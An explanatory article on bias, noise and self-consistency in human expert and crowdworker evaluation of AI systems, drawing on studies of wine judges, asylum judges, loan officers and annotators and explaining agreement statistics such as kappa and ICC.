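# Bias and inconsistency in expert evaluation of AI systems

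## What is known about bias and inconsistency in expert judgment

Expert evaluation of AI systems means asking people with professional knowledge to judge a system's outputs, the soundness of the tests used on it, or the danger it poses. For example, a physician might mark a chatbot's answer about chest pain as safe or unsafe. A mathematician might check whether the official answers in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems) are right. A machine-learning researcher might estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers use judgments like the physician's to train and compare models, so errors in those judgments can carry over into the models and the comparisons.

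Researchers have long known that irrelevant factors, such as the order in which cases arrive, can sway people who make judgments for a living, and that these people often contradict their own earlier verdicts. The question here is whether the same is true of people who evaluate AI. The older evidence comes from wine competitions, courts and banks. Its methods are as relevant as its results, because the same tests that detect inconsistency in wine judges also work on people who evaluate chatbot answers.

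Many experiments on AI evaluation used crowdworkers, who are hired online to rate items and are not required to have expertise. We can only infer how the results of these experiments apply to expert raters, such as physicians, code maintainers or machine-learning researchers, who have professional knowledge of what they are judging.

### Bias, noise and agreement

Suppose a chatbot's answer deserves 6 points out of 10, and three physicians each give it 8. They agree perfectly, but their scores are all too high. This is bias, or error in the same direction across judgments. Three other physicians give the answer 4, 6 and 8. This unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical is noise. Averaging corrects the second panel's error, since its mean is exactly 6, but the first panel's mean is still 8.

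The arithmetic is simple if errors are independent from rater to rater. The expected squared error of the mean of n ratings is

bias² + (noise variance ÷ n).

If every rater has a bias of 2 points and a noise variance of 4, the expected squared error is 8 for one rater, 5 for the average of four, and 4.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding more raters cannot reduce it below 4, the square of the bias.

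The same rating habit can count as bias or as noise, depending on the perspective. A physician who always scores two points lower than colleagues has a bias, called rater severity. For a developer whose answers are assigned to harsh or lenient physicians at random, those differences in severity are noise. An order effect, a change in a judgment caused by when the rater sees an item or what the rater saw before it, can also be either. If every rater sees one system's answers first, an order effect favours or harms that system every time. If a computer shuffles the order separately for each rater, the effect mostly becomes noise, which averaging can reduce.

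Test-retest consistency is how consistently one rater gives the same judgment on the same item at a later time. A physician who marks an answer safe in March and unsafe in April, with no new information, is inconsistent on that item. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. One physician may insist that every answer about chest pain tell the reader to call an ambulance, while another accepts advice to see a doctor the same day. Both could repeat all their verdicts a month later and still disagree with each other on half the answers.

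Raters who cannot reproduce their own scores are unlikely to reproduce anyone else's. In the standard statistical model of test scores, the expected correlation between two raters is the correlation between their settled opinions multiplied by the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations. If both raters have a test-retest correlation of 0.5, their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even if their settled opinions are identical. If those opinions correlate at 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.35. Low agreement on a panel can therefore come from differences in standards, from inconsistency within each rater, or from both, and telling these apart requires repeat ratings.

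### The same wine, three times

Wine competitions provide the best-known test of whether experts agree with themselves. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed judging from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 expert judges each year. Each panel of four judges blind-tasted a flight of 30 wines. Three glasses in each flight came from the same bottle, so the judges scored that wine three times without knowing it. Differences between a judge's three scores therefore could not come from differences between bottles or from changes in taste over the years.

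About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The other 80 percent also varied, but over a narrower range (Los Angeles Times, 2009). Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. People evaluating chatbots might likewise be more consistent about plainly broken answers than about decent ones, but Hodgson's finding covers only wine.

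Bodington's (2023) review, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, notes that palate fatigue, the taste left by the previous glass, and differences in air and temperature can all lead a judge to score the same wine differently. The scatter in Hodgson's triplicates therefore reflects the tasting conditions as well as the judge. A written answer does not change between readings, so rating it twice is in that respect a cleaner test of the judge's consistency.

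On the scale of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, bronze starts at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90, so a judge who gives the same wine 89 and then 90 has moved it from silver to gold. Moving from bronze to gold takes at least six points. Judges seem to be well aware of these thresholds. Bodington cites an analysis of about 8,400 ratings on this scale in which scores clustered just below them. He concludes that it may be safer to treat scores as ranked categories than as measurements, since the step from 89 to 90 may mean more to the judge than the step from 86 to 87.

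Wine judges still agree to some extent about quality, so their scores are not random. Using data from the California State Fair, Bodington shows that correlations between pairs of judges on the same wines are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which means much of each score also depends on the individual judge.

The square-root rule above implies that judges with stable differences of opinion will, on average, agree with themselves more than with each other. Even if each expert on a panel is consistent, the verdict can depend on which experts were chosen, and asking one of them twice would not reveal this. Bodington, drawing on the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, notes that the scatter in judgments varies from case to case in physicians' diagnoses, fingerprint identifications and criminal sentences, as it does with wine. This kind of inconsistency helps explain why simple formulas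 often outperform experts.

### Order in courts, banks and baseball

To show an order effect in real decisions, a researcher has to rule out that the pattern comes from the order in which strong and weak cases arrived. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) addresses this problem in three settings. It tests whether a "yes" to one case makes a "yes" to the next less likely, controlling for the decision-maker's general leniency and for what the researchers could observe about the case. If cases arrive in random order and are decided on merit alone, the previous decision should not predict the next one.

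The first set was 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in United States asylum courts between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges take them in the order they arrive. The second set came from an experiment in India, where other researchers had recruited working loan officers, with an average of ten years in banking, to approve or reject real past loan applications. The officers reviewed six files per session, in random order. The third set was pitch calls by Major League Baseball umpires. Pitches are not randomized, but cameras record where each ball crosses the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same location.

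| Decision-makers | Change in the chance of a "yes" after a previous "yes" |
|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all decisions | −0.5 percentage points |
| Asylum judges with middling grant rates, consecutive cases on the same day and of the same type | −3.3 points |
| Loan officers on flat pay | −8 points |
| Loan officers on flat pay with middling approval rates | −23 points |
| Umpires ("yes" = strike), same pitch location | −1.5 points |

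In all three settings, people tend to alternate their decisions. The asylum figure that readers are most likely to see is 3.3 points, but it comes from a selected part of the data. The effect across all asylum decisions is 0.5 points, about a sixth as large. The selection was made because a judge who denies nearly everyone from a given country has almost no room to alternate, and including such judges dilutes the average.

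Chen and colleagues also convert these numbers into a share of reversed decisions, which is easier to grasp. Call the share of approvals a and the change after a previous approval β. If the previous case had no influence, every case would have the chance a. With the influence, the chance after an approval moves by β(1 − a), and the chance after a denial moves by βa in the opposite direction. Approvals come before a share a of the cases and denials before a share 1 − a, so the total comes to

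share reversed = −2βa(1 − a).

The formula gives 1.6 percent of decisions for asylum judges in the selected sample, 2.6 percent for loan officers on flat pay, and 9 percent for those with moderate approval rates. With the full-sample asylum figures (β = −0.005, a grant rate of 0.29), it gives about 0.2 percent, or one decision in 500. Such an error is grave for the person deported, but these errors are a tiny share of what goes wrong. Which judge an applicant drew mattered far more than which case came before. According to the same paper, over a single four-year period in the New York court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10 percent of their cases and three others in more than 80 percent.

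The conditions that changed the size of the effect are perhaps more useful to know than its average. Among asylum judges, the effect was larger when the two cases concerned applicants of the same nationality and weaker in judges with more than eight years of experience, the median. Among umpires, it more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is least obvious. Among loan officers, it depended on how they were paid. Under flat pay, they received 20 rupees for approving any loan, good or bad, and nothing for rejecting one. When pay rewarded correct decisions, the effect across all officers became statistically indistinguishable from zero, although officers with middling approval rates still showed a drop of about 5 points. The experiment may have encouraged alternation, because the officers knew that roughly two thirds of the files came from loans that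 had performed well, and someone with six files to judge might try to match that share.

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end, as the explanation. Someone who has just approved a strong case expects the next one to be weaker and judges it accordingly. They cannot fully rule out a rival explanation, contrast, in which a decent case looks poor because it follows an excellent one. The difference matters little for evaluation design, because under both explanations the verdict on an item depends on the item before it.

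### The hungry judges

A more famous study of order has a weaker design. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, who had over 22 years of experience on average and sat on two parole boards. The judges took two meal breaks a day. They ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time at the start of each session. That rate fell steadily to nearly zero by the end of the session, then jumped back to about 65 percent after the meal. The paper suggests that mental depletion leads judges to fall back on the easier decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

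Critics object that the order of cases was not random, and the paper's account of the procedure supports them. With rare exceptions, a case's place in the queue depended on when the prisoner's attorney arrived. Danziger and colleagues checked whether the seriousness of the crime, earlier imprisonments, time served or access to a rehabilitation programme varied systematically with place in the queue, and report no sign of deliberate ordering. They also argue that judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next cases were, and that attorneys could not see how the session was going. These checks make a deliberate arrangement unlikely, but they do not rule out other differences between cases linked to arrival time. The regressions do not account for the attorney's quality, or for whether the prisoner had an attorney. If able attorneys tended to arrive early with well-prepared cases, that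 would produce part of the same decline in favourable rulings even if judges did not tire.

The drop to nearly zero also deserves caution. Judges took the morning break after anywhere from 2 to 28 cases, so only the long sessions supply the late points on the graph. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* added a footnote explaining that the rate fell steeply but, on most days, did not quite reach zero. Nearly half of the rulings that the study counts as rejections were postponements.

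Fatigue may well have contributed to the 65-point swing in the parole study. But that swing is far larger than the 8-point effect in the loan-officer experiment, which randomized case order and found the effect among officers with no financial reason to be accurate. The comparison is loose, because the parole study measured a decline over a whole session and the loan-officer experiment measured the influence of the previous case. Still, the study without randomization reported by far the larger effect, so its case order is a plausible explanation for the difference. The parole study is better evidence that order effects are worth testing for than of how large they are.

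Wine tasters also show order effects. Bodington cites experiments from the 1950s in which tasters favoured the first wines in a sequence, and a 2009 experiment in which knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favour the first and the last. The tasting procedure may matter, since some competitions let judges taste again before they settle their scores, while others make them score each glass before the next one arrives. Across wine, courts, banks and baseball, order effects are common enough to check for, and expertise does not reliably prevent them, but their size varies too much to apply an estimate from one setting to another.

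### How researchers measure agreement

The plainest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who pay no attention to the items will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

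kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance term depends on how often each rater uses each label. Two physicians who each label 200 chatbot answers and agree on 150 of them, or 75 percent, can therefore have a different kappa from another pair with the same rate of agreement.

| | Labels equally common | One label dominates |
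|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 75 | 150 |
| Both say unacceptable | 75 | 0 |
| Only the first says unacceptable | 25 | 20 |
| Only the second says unacceptable | 25 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | −0.14 |

In the left column, each physician calls half the answers acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. In the right column, the first physician calls 90 percent acceptable and the second 85 percent. Chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa falls to −0.03 ÷ 0.22, or about −0.14.

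Kappa is negative here because the two physicians never agree on which answer is bad. They agree on 150 answers because both consider most answers fine, so the 75 percent agreement rate overstates their reliability if the purpose is to find bad answers. However, a low kappa does not prove that raters are careless when one label is much more common than the other, since a few disputed items can lower it substantially. Readers need the label frequencies alongside kappa, especially for safety ratings, where harmful outputs may be rare.

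For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from raters and error. In one common version,

ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + error variance).

Suppose that real differences between answers contribute a variance of 4, differences in severity between raters contribute 1, and leftover error contributes 3. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance due to real differences, is then 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 for a single rater. For the average of four raters' scores, it is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, because averaging cuts the rater and error variances to a quarter of their size. Publications report both figures as the ICC, so readers who see 0.8 for a panel's average can overestimate how reliable each member is.

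Like kappa, the ICC depends on the items being rated. If the same raters score answers that differ less, with an item variance of 1, the single-rater ICC drops to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, even though the raters are no worse. This is likely to matter when experts compare several AI systems whose answers are all fairly good.

Neither kappa nor the ICC can detect a bias that all the raters share. If all the physicians on a panel prefer long answers, they will agree more, and both statistics will go up. High agreement rules out a good deal of noise, but determining whether the raters are right requires an outside standard.

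### Reasons to expect the same in AI evaluation, and reasons to doubt it

The simplest reason to expect similar problems in AI evaluation is that the same experts do the judging, and physicians' judgment does not become steadier when they rate chatbot transcripts instead of assessing patients. The work also shares features with tasks in which experts were inconsistent. Raters often face a long queue of short, similar items, and asylum judges alternated their decisions most when consecutive cases were similar and fell on the same day. Fatigue is a plausible danger too. After Hodgson's study, the organisers of the California competition planned to cut the number of wines per day from as many as 150 or more to as few as 75, the Los Angeles Times reported. The plan was a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence that shorter days make judges steadier. Many rating scales for AI are also vague.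 If "helpful, 4 out of 5" has no agreed meaning, each rater has to supply one, and may supply a different one later in the day.

AI evaluators can hide the name of the system behind each answer, a safeguard many judges lack. Without it, expectations can bias ratings. Bodington cites an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey. Blinding should reduce this bias as long as an answer's style doesn't reveal which system wrote it. It does little to reduce noise, however, as Hodgson's judges were inconsistent even though they tasted blind.

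Written rubrics, which tell raters what to look for and how to score it, should reduce the differences between raters, but the reduction probably depends on how many cases the rubric settles. Baseball's strike zone is very exact, and the order effect there was small and occurred mostly on borderline pitches. Asylum law also has a written standard, a "well-founded fear" of persecution, yet judges in one courthouse had grant rates ranging from below 10 percent to above 80 percent. A rubric that asks whether an answer names the correct dose is closer to the strike zone, so it should probably produce more agreement than one that asks whether the answer is "appropriate," which is closer to the asylum standard.

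When a rater can check an answer, as a code maintainer can by running a program or a mathematician by working through a proof, there should be less room for mood, neighbouring items and first impressions to affect the judgment. But the check has to be available when the rater decides. The researchers in the loan study knew how the banks had decided and which loans had later defaulted, but the loan officers could not see this and classified only about 65 percent of the files correctly. Much of what experts judge in AI is even harder to check, such as the quality of an explanation, the soundness of medical advice in an unusual case, or the chance of a disaster decades away. Paying for accuracy made the loan officers' judgments much steadier, but it is hard to arrange in such cases because somebody has to know the right answer before anyone can reward it.

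## Repeat ratings: whether evaluators agree with themselves

Hodgson's test of wine judges also works on people who evaluate AI. A researcher takes some answers from early in a rater's queue, gives them new identifiers, mixes them into a later batch and counts how many verdicts change. The rater should not know which items are repeats, because someone who spots one may try to recall the earlier verdict.

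Repeat ratings can show whether evaluators are consistent even when the correct answers are unknown. The item, the evaluator and the instructions stay the same, so a changed rating must come from something about the evaluator or the occasion. However, repeat ratings don't reveal a steady bias, because it affects both ratings alike.

A rater may also change an answer for a good reason, such as having learned something since the first rating or noticing a mistake they missed the first time. The direction of the changes can help distinguish noise from a shift in judgment. If a rater changes ten answers from "safe" to "unsafe" and ten the other way, the rater is probably wavering. If eighteen change to "unsafe" and two to "safe", the rater has probably become stricter.

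### How long to wait

Text has a disadvantage compared with wine, which is that people recognise it. A physician who remembers a chatbot's odd advice about aspirin may also remember marking it unsafe, and may repeat the verdict without judging the answer again. Suppose a rater remembers and copies a share m of the earlier verdicts, and has a self-agreement of s on the rest. The observed self-agreement is then

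m + (1 − m)s.

If s is 75 percent, a rater who remembers one verdict in five will appear to be 80 percent consistent, and a rater who remembers two in five will appear to be 85 percent consistent. (Repeat runs of an automated judge avoid this problem as long as each run starts without a record of the last.)

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on how the time between repeat annotations affects consistency. In one, annotators matched the words of a text to the words of its translation, then did it again after one week, two weeks or a month. Their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. In the other, people repeated their ratings of sentiment intensity after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and they contradicted themselves more often after longer gaps. Either fading memory or standards that shift over time would explain both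 results.

Neither experiment shows how long the gap must be before memory stops mattering. Waiting longer also mixes more real changes of opinion in with the noise. Forecasters asked again after three years, for example, may answer differently because the world has changed. For labels on short texts, two weeks seems a reasonable compromise, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose it for their experiments. A memorable item, such as a long answer with one bizarre error, may need a longer gap.

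### How rarely researchers check

Abercrombie and colleagues also searched the main archive of language-processing research for papers that report self-agreement. They found 56 among more than 80,000, or less than 0.07 percent. The share must be higher among papers that collect human labels, since many in the archive collect none, but 56 is still very few for a field that relies heavily on human labels. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation, mostly human evaluation of translation quality.

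Many of these papers also used a weak version of the test. Fifteen gave too little information to work out how much time passed between the two ratings, and most of the others repeated items within the same session, when evaluators are most likely to remember their first rating. Papers that gave a reason for collecting repeat ratings usually mentioned quality control. By contrast, papers in some areas of medicine, such as physiotherapy and speech pathology, frequently report how consistent each rater is.

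### Crowdworkers after two weeks

For their own experiments, Abercrombie and colleagues hired crowdworkers in the United States, all native English speakers whose previous clients had approved all their work. The workers decided whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word or phrase referred to something (the "anaphora" task). Each of the four tasks had 50 items and two rounds, two weeks apart. Thirty people began the first task, and 16 finished both rounds of all four.

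| Task | Possible labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The crowdworkers contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people. An earlier study of hate-speech labels, which used the same recruitment platform and a similar gap between ratings, found 74.5 percent self-agreement.

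The figure probably overstates how often crowdworkers contradict themselves on ordinary material, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some of the contradictions may also come from inattention. But nearly half the people who started dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

The percentages are also not directly comparable across tasks. Someone guessing at random will repeat a label half the time with two equally common labels, but only a third of the time with three. If the labels were equally common, the kappa for offensive language, which has two labels, would be (0.744 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.49, and the kappa for sentiment, which has three, would be about 0.54. Although sentiment has the lower self-agreement in the table, the crowdworkers may have been slightly more consistent on it after correcting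 for chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat ratings would also reveal why people disagree. If each person is consistent but different people give different answers, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If people also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict the agreement rates, and the two often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Repeat ratings can show that a rater is inconsistent on an item, but this experiment gives little support for using them to explain why.

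### Hidden repeats in two papers from 2026

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied antithesis, the habit of defining a claim by what it is not. Two of them, both experienced language-processing researchers, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. They worked independently and did not know which paper each sentence came from. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, so each researcher labelled 80 items twice.

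When rating items again, the first researcher kept 61 of the 80 labels (76 percent) and the second kept 67 (84 percent). With only 80 repeats each, the gap could easily be chance. The 95 percent intervals overlap, running from about 66 to 84 percent for the first researcher and about 74 to 90 percent for the second. In a later set that included text written by GPT models, both kept 80 percent.

Most of the changes were small. Eleven of the first researcher's 19 changes, and 11 of the second's 13, were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Counting only changes to or from "annoying", the two researchers were consistent on 91 and 98 percent of the repeats, respectively. But both rarely used "annoying", and someone who applied it at random to 9 percent of items on each pass, roughly the first researcher's rate, would agree with themselves about 84 percent of the time.

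The two researchers disagreed much more with each other than with themselves about what was annoying. One labelled 91 uses annoying and the other 66, but only 19 were the same. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects differences in taste more than each person's own inconsistency. More repeat ratings would therefore do little to increase agreement between the two.

In the same study, the second researcher found 5.6 percent of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which came on a different day. The hidden repeats could not directly reveal this shift because both readings of each repeated item were in the same batch. Detecting changes between days requires repeating some of the first day's items on the second.

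The other paper, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is about how similar the outputs of different language models are. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers to the same question on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, meaning and form separately. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs twice, with at least 12 items in between and the two answers in reverse order the second time.

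The annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 19 of 24 for meaning and 18 of 24 for form. No rating moved by more than one point. The annotators also gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 checks in which the two answers were identical, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of the changes. With only 24 repeats, the 95 percent interval for overall similarity runs from roughly 47 to 82 percent, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each annotator contributing three of the repeats.

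Reversing the pair makes it harder to recognise, but it also makes a changed rating harder to interpret, because the annotator may have been inconsistent over time or may have been influenced by which answer came first. Similarity should be the same in either direction, so order probably matters less here than when people choose the better answer. Repeating half the pairs in the original order and half in reverse would help separate the two causes. The first half would measure consistency over time, and any extra changes in the second half would point to position bias.

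### Few repeat ratings by experts

Blind repeat ratings by experts are scarce in AI evaluation. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to include them. It hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care to judge answers to real patients' questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 wrote the others. Each physician rated 150 answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. At the end of the study, each physician re-rated six answers they had seen at the beginning.

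Bologna and colleagues caution that this sample is too small to support recommendations. A physician who repeated five of six verdicts would have a self-agreement of 83 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 44 to 97 percent. The physician could be almost always consistent or no more consistent than chance.

Cost does not fully explain why there were so few repeats. The physicians earned 25 dollars an hour and took about four minutes to judge a whole answer. At that pace, 40 repeats would have taken each physician about two hours and 40 minutes and cost less than 70 dollars. Besides self-agreement, studies in this field often leave out agreement between experts. Of 14 clinical studies with expert ratings that Bologna and colleagues reviewed, only four reported it.

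Researchers in machine translation have studied this more. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tests a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation, and measures whether the same annotator gives similar scores and marks the same errors on a second pass. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a related procedure in which expert annotators revise their own and other people's error marks. This can improve the marks, but it is not a blind repeat, because annotators can see the earlier marks, which may pull their new judgment towards them (anchoring).

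Maintainers who rejected patches that had already been merged also contradicted an earlier verdict, though not necessarily their own. The antithesis study is therefore among the better evidence on whether experts agree with themselves, even though it covers only two researchers reporting what annoys them. It is unknown whether physicians contradict themselves on a quarter of chatbot answers, as the crowdworkers did on their items.

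### Self-agreement as a ceiling on measured accuracy

An inconsistent rater also makes anything compared with that rater look less accurate. Suppose each answer is either safe or unsafe, and a rater gets each one wrong with probability p, independently each time. The rater gives the same verdict twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so self-agreement is

s = (1 − p)² + p².

Solving for p, and assuming the rater is right more often than wrong, gives

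p = (1 − √(2s − 1)) ÷ 2.

If self-agreement is 75 percent, the rater's error rate p is about 0.146, or roughly 15 percent. A flawless automated judge would match this rater only when the rater is right, about 85 percent of the time. A developer who treats the rater's verdicts as the truth would conclude that the judge is wrong about 15 percent of the time.

The same noise makes good and bad judges look more alike. A flawless judge would match the rater 85.4 percent of the time. A judge that is wrong on 10 percent of items, with errors independent of the rater's, would match 0.9 × 0.854 + 0.1 × 0.146, or about 78 percent, of the time. The 10-point difference in the judges' accuracy therefore appears as a difference of only about seven points in their agreement with the rater.

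The ceiling of 85 percent assumes that the rater is equally likely to err on every item. If the rater is instead always right on half the items and tosses a coin on the other half, self-agreement is still 75 percent, but the rater is wrong a quarter of the time, so a flawless judge would match only 75 percent of the verdicts. As long as the rater is never wrong more than half the time on any item, the ceiling must lie between 75 and 85 percent. It could be lower if the rater holds firm but mistaken beliefs and so repeats the same errors. An automated judge that copied those errors could then match the rater more often than a flawless one would.

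Abercrombie and colleagues note that researchers often treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on model performance. In the simple model above, that limit is too low. Two raters who each make independent errors 15 percent of the time will agree with each other on 75 percent of items, while a flawless judge will agree with either of them on 85 percent. An automated judge that agrees with a rater on 80 percent of items therefore exceeds the human figure but still falls short of a flawless judge.

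The model also gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. On offensive language, the crowdworkers agreed with themselves 74.4 percent of the time and with each other 68.3 percent. If s is the rate of self-agreement and q is the share of items on which two people's settled opinions match, their expected agreement is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). This puts q at about 88 percent. By this estimate, most of their disagreement came from inconsistency, although the calculation assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent on every item and that nobody remembered earlier answers.

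Combining several raters' verdicts raises the limit on how often a judge can agree with them. If three raters each err independently 15 percent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only about 6 percent of the time, so a flawless judge would match it on about 94 percent of items. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares automated judges of emotional-support answers with the average of two experts' ratings, and cautions that agreement with such an average can exceed the agreement between the experts themselves. Higher agreement with the average does not mean that the automated judge is better than either expert.

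## Experiments on order, suggestions and swapped choices

Repeat ratings cannot reveal a consistent bias. To find one, a researcher has to change something that should make no difference, such as which of two answers comes first, and see whether the verdicts change. Randomly assigning evaluators to versions also helps, because the groups are then unlikely to differ in other ways.

Most raters in the studies below were crowdworkers, and the rest were students or paid annotators. None of the studies set out to test physicians, code maintainers or machine-learning researchers.

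### Order within a pair

Developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. One answer has to come first, and position bias could make people more or less likely to choose it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for training reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The company Scale AI sent each pair of answers to between three and five annotators. They rated each answer separately, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. They could not choose a tie. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. On these averages, the second answer was better in 41.6 percent of pairs, the first was better in 36.5 percent, and the rest were tied.

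The gap of 5.1 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The dataset's figures imply roughly 9,100 pairs, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 7 points. But the annotators never saw the same pairs in the opposite order, so the gap may not be caused by position. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression.

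The separate ratings have almost the same gap, with the second answer scoring higher on helpfulness in 39.3 percent of pairs and the first in 33.9 percent. This could mean that the second answers really were better, but the annotators saw both answers when they gave these ratings, so reading order could also have affected the scores. Reversing the order of a random half of the pairs would have separated the two explanations, because stronger models could then not have been concentrated in second place.

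Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. The judges were native speakers who worked for Karya, a data company that recruits across India with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. They judged pairs of answers on their phones, without seeing the models' names, and could choose either answer or a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Watts and colleagues picked 10 percent of the pairs at random, nearly 2,000, and added copies with the answers in reverse order. On average, more than 90 percent of the verdicts stayed the same.

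The third study, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), is mainly about automated judges but includes an experiment on people. Koo and colleagues hired 75 crowdworkers with long records of approved work. Each worker saw 15 pairs of answers in both orders and chose the more coherent answer each time. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the worker chose the same position twice, such as the first answer in both orders. They calculated separate rates for first and last position and reported the larger, 20 percent.

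That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone choosing at random would pick the answer shown first both times on about 25 percent of pairs, and the answer shown second both times on another 25 percent. The workers did better than that, but 20 percent does not prove position bias, because noise alone could produce it. A worker who ignores position but chooses the answer they usually like less 28 percent of the time would pick the answer shown first both times on 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20 percent, of pairs, and the answer shown second both times just as often. Position bias would appear as a difference between the two rates, and Koo and colleagues report only one of these rates for people.

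### Why the results for pairs look so different

Part of the difference is in what the researchers counted. Imagine a rater who sees 100 pairs in both orders. On 70 of them, the rater prefers the same answer both times. On 18, the rater picks the first place twice, and on 12 the second place twice. The same behaviour produces three very different numbers:

| Measure | Result for this rater |
|---|---|
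| Verdicts unchanged after reversal, as Watts and colleagues counted | 70% |
| The more common place chosen twice, as Koo and colleagues counted | 18% |
| Gap between the two places over all choices, as Wang and colleagues counted | 6 points |

The rater chose the first position 106 times and the second 94 times, which gives the 6-point gap. This rater changes their verdict on 30 percent of pairs but leans only slightly towards the first position, because most of the changes cancel out.

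The Karya workers' verdicts were also more consistent because they were majority votes. If three raters each contradict themselves on a quarter of items, as the crowdworkers did after two weeks, their majority verdict would still stay the same on about 89 percent of items, assuming their errors are independent.

Finally, the Karya workers could call a tie when two answers were close, and a tie in both orders counted as an unchanged verdict. Koo and colleagues' workers had to pick one, so position and chance had more influence on their verdicts for close pairs. Any bias people have towards one position is probably modest. Wang and colleagues note that their gap is small compared with the order effects other researchers have found in automated judges. A 5-point bias could still decide a comparison between two systems of nearly equal quality if one system's answers always come second.

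### Order across a session

The cleanest test of order over a whole session used circles instead of AI answers. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed 240 crowdworkers five circles of different sizes, one at a time. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers, chosen at random. The workers judged where each circle ranked in the whole set, from the smallest tenth to the largest tenth. They could not revise earlier answers, and they earned more for accuracy. Because circle size is objective, the errors came from poor memory or from not knowing what was still to come.

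The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared in a session. The largest circle got higher scores when it appeared later, though this effect was weaker. Scores for different circles were therefore closer together at the start of a session.

Wang and Pananjady explain this with a simple model. Someone who has seen one circle has no idea whether it is large or small for the set, so the safest score is in the middle. After two circles, the rater knows which is larger, but not whether both are large. If the circle in position t ranks r-th from the bottom among those seen so far, the model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

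score = r ÷ (t + 1).

The first circle gets 1/2 whatever its size, the second gets 1/3 or 2/3, and by the fifth, scores can range from 1/6 to 5/6. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, this rule gives the smallest expected squared error of any method that scores items as they arrive. Early scores can therefore bunch together even when the evaluator is neither tired nor careless, because someone who doesn't yet know the range of quality should avoid extreme scores at first.

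The workers did not follow the rule exactly. They gave larger circles higher scores even in first position, perhaps because they compared the circles with the shapes in the instructions or with the screen.

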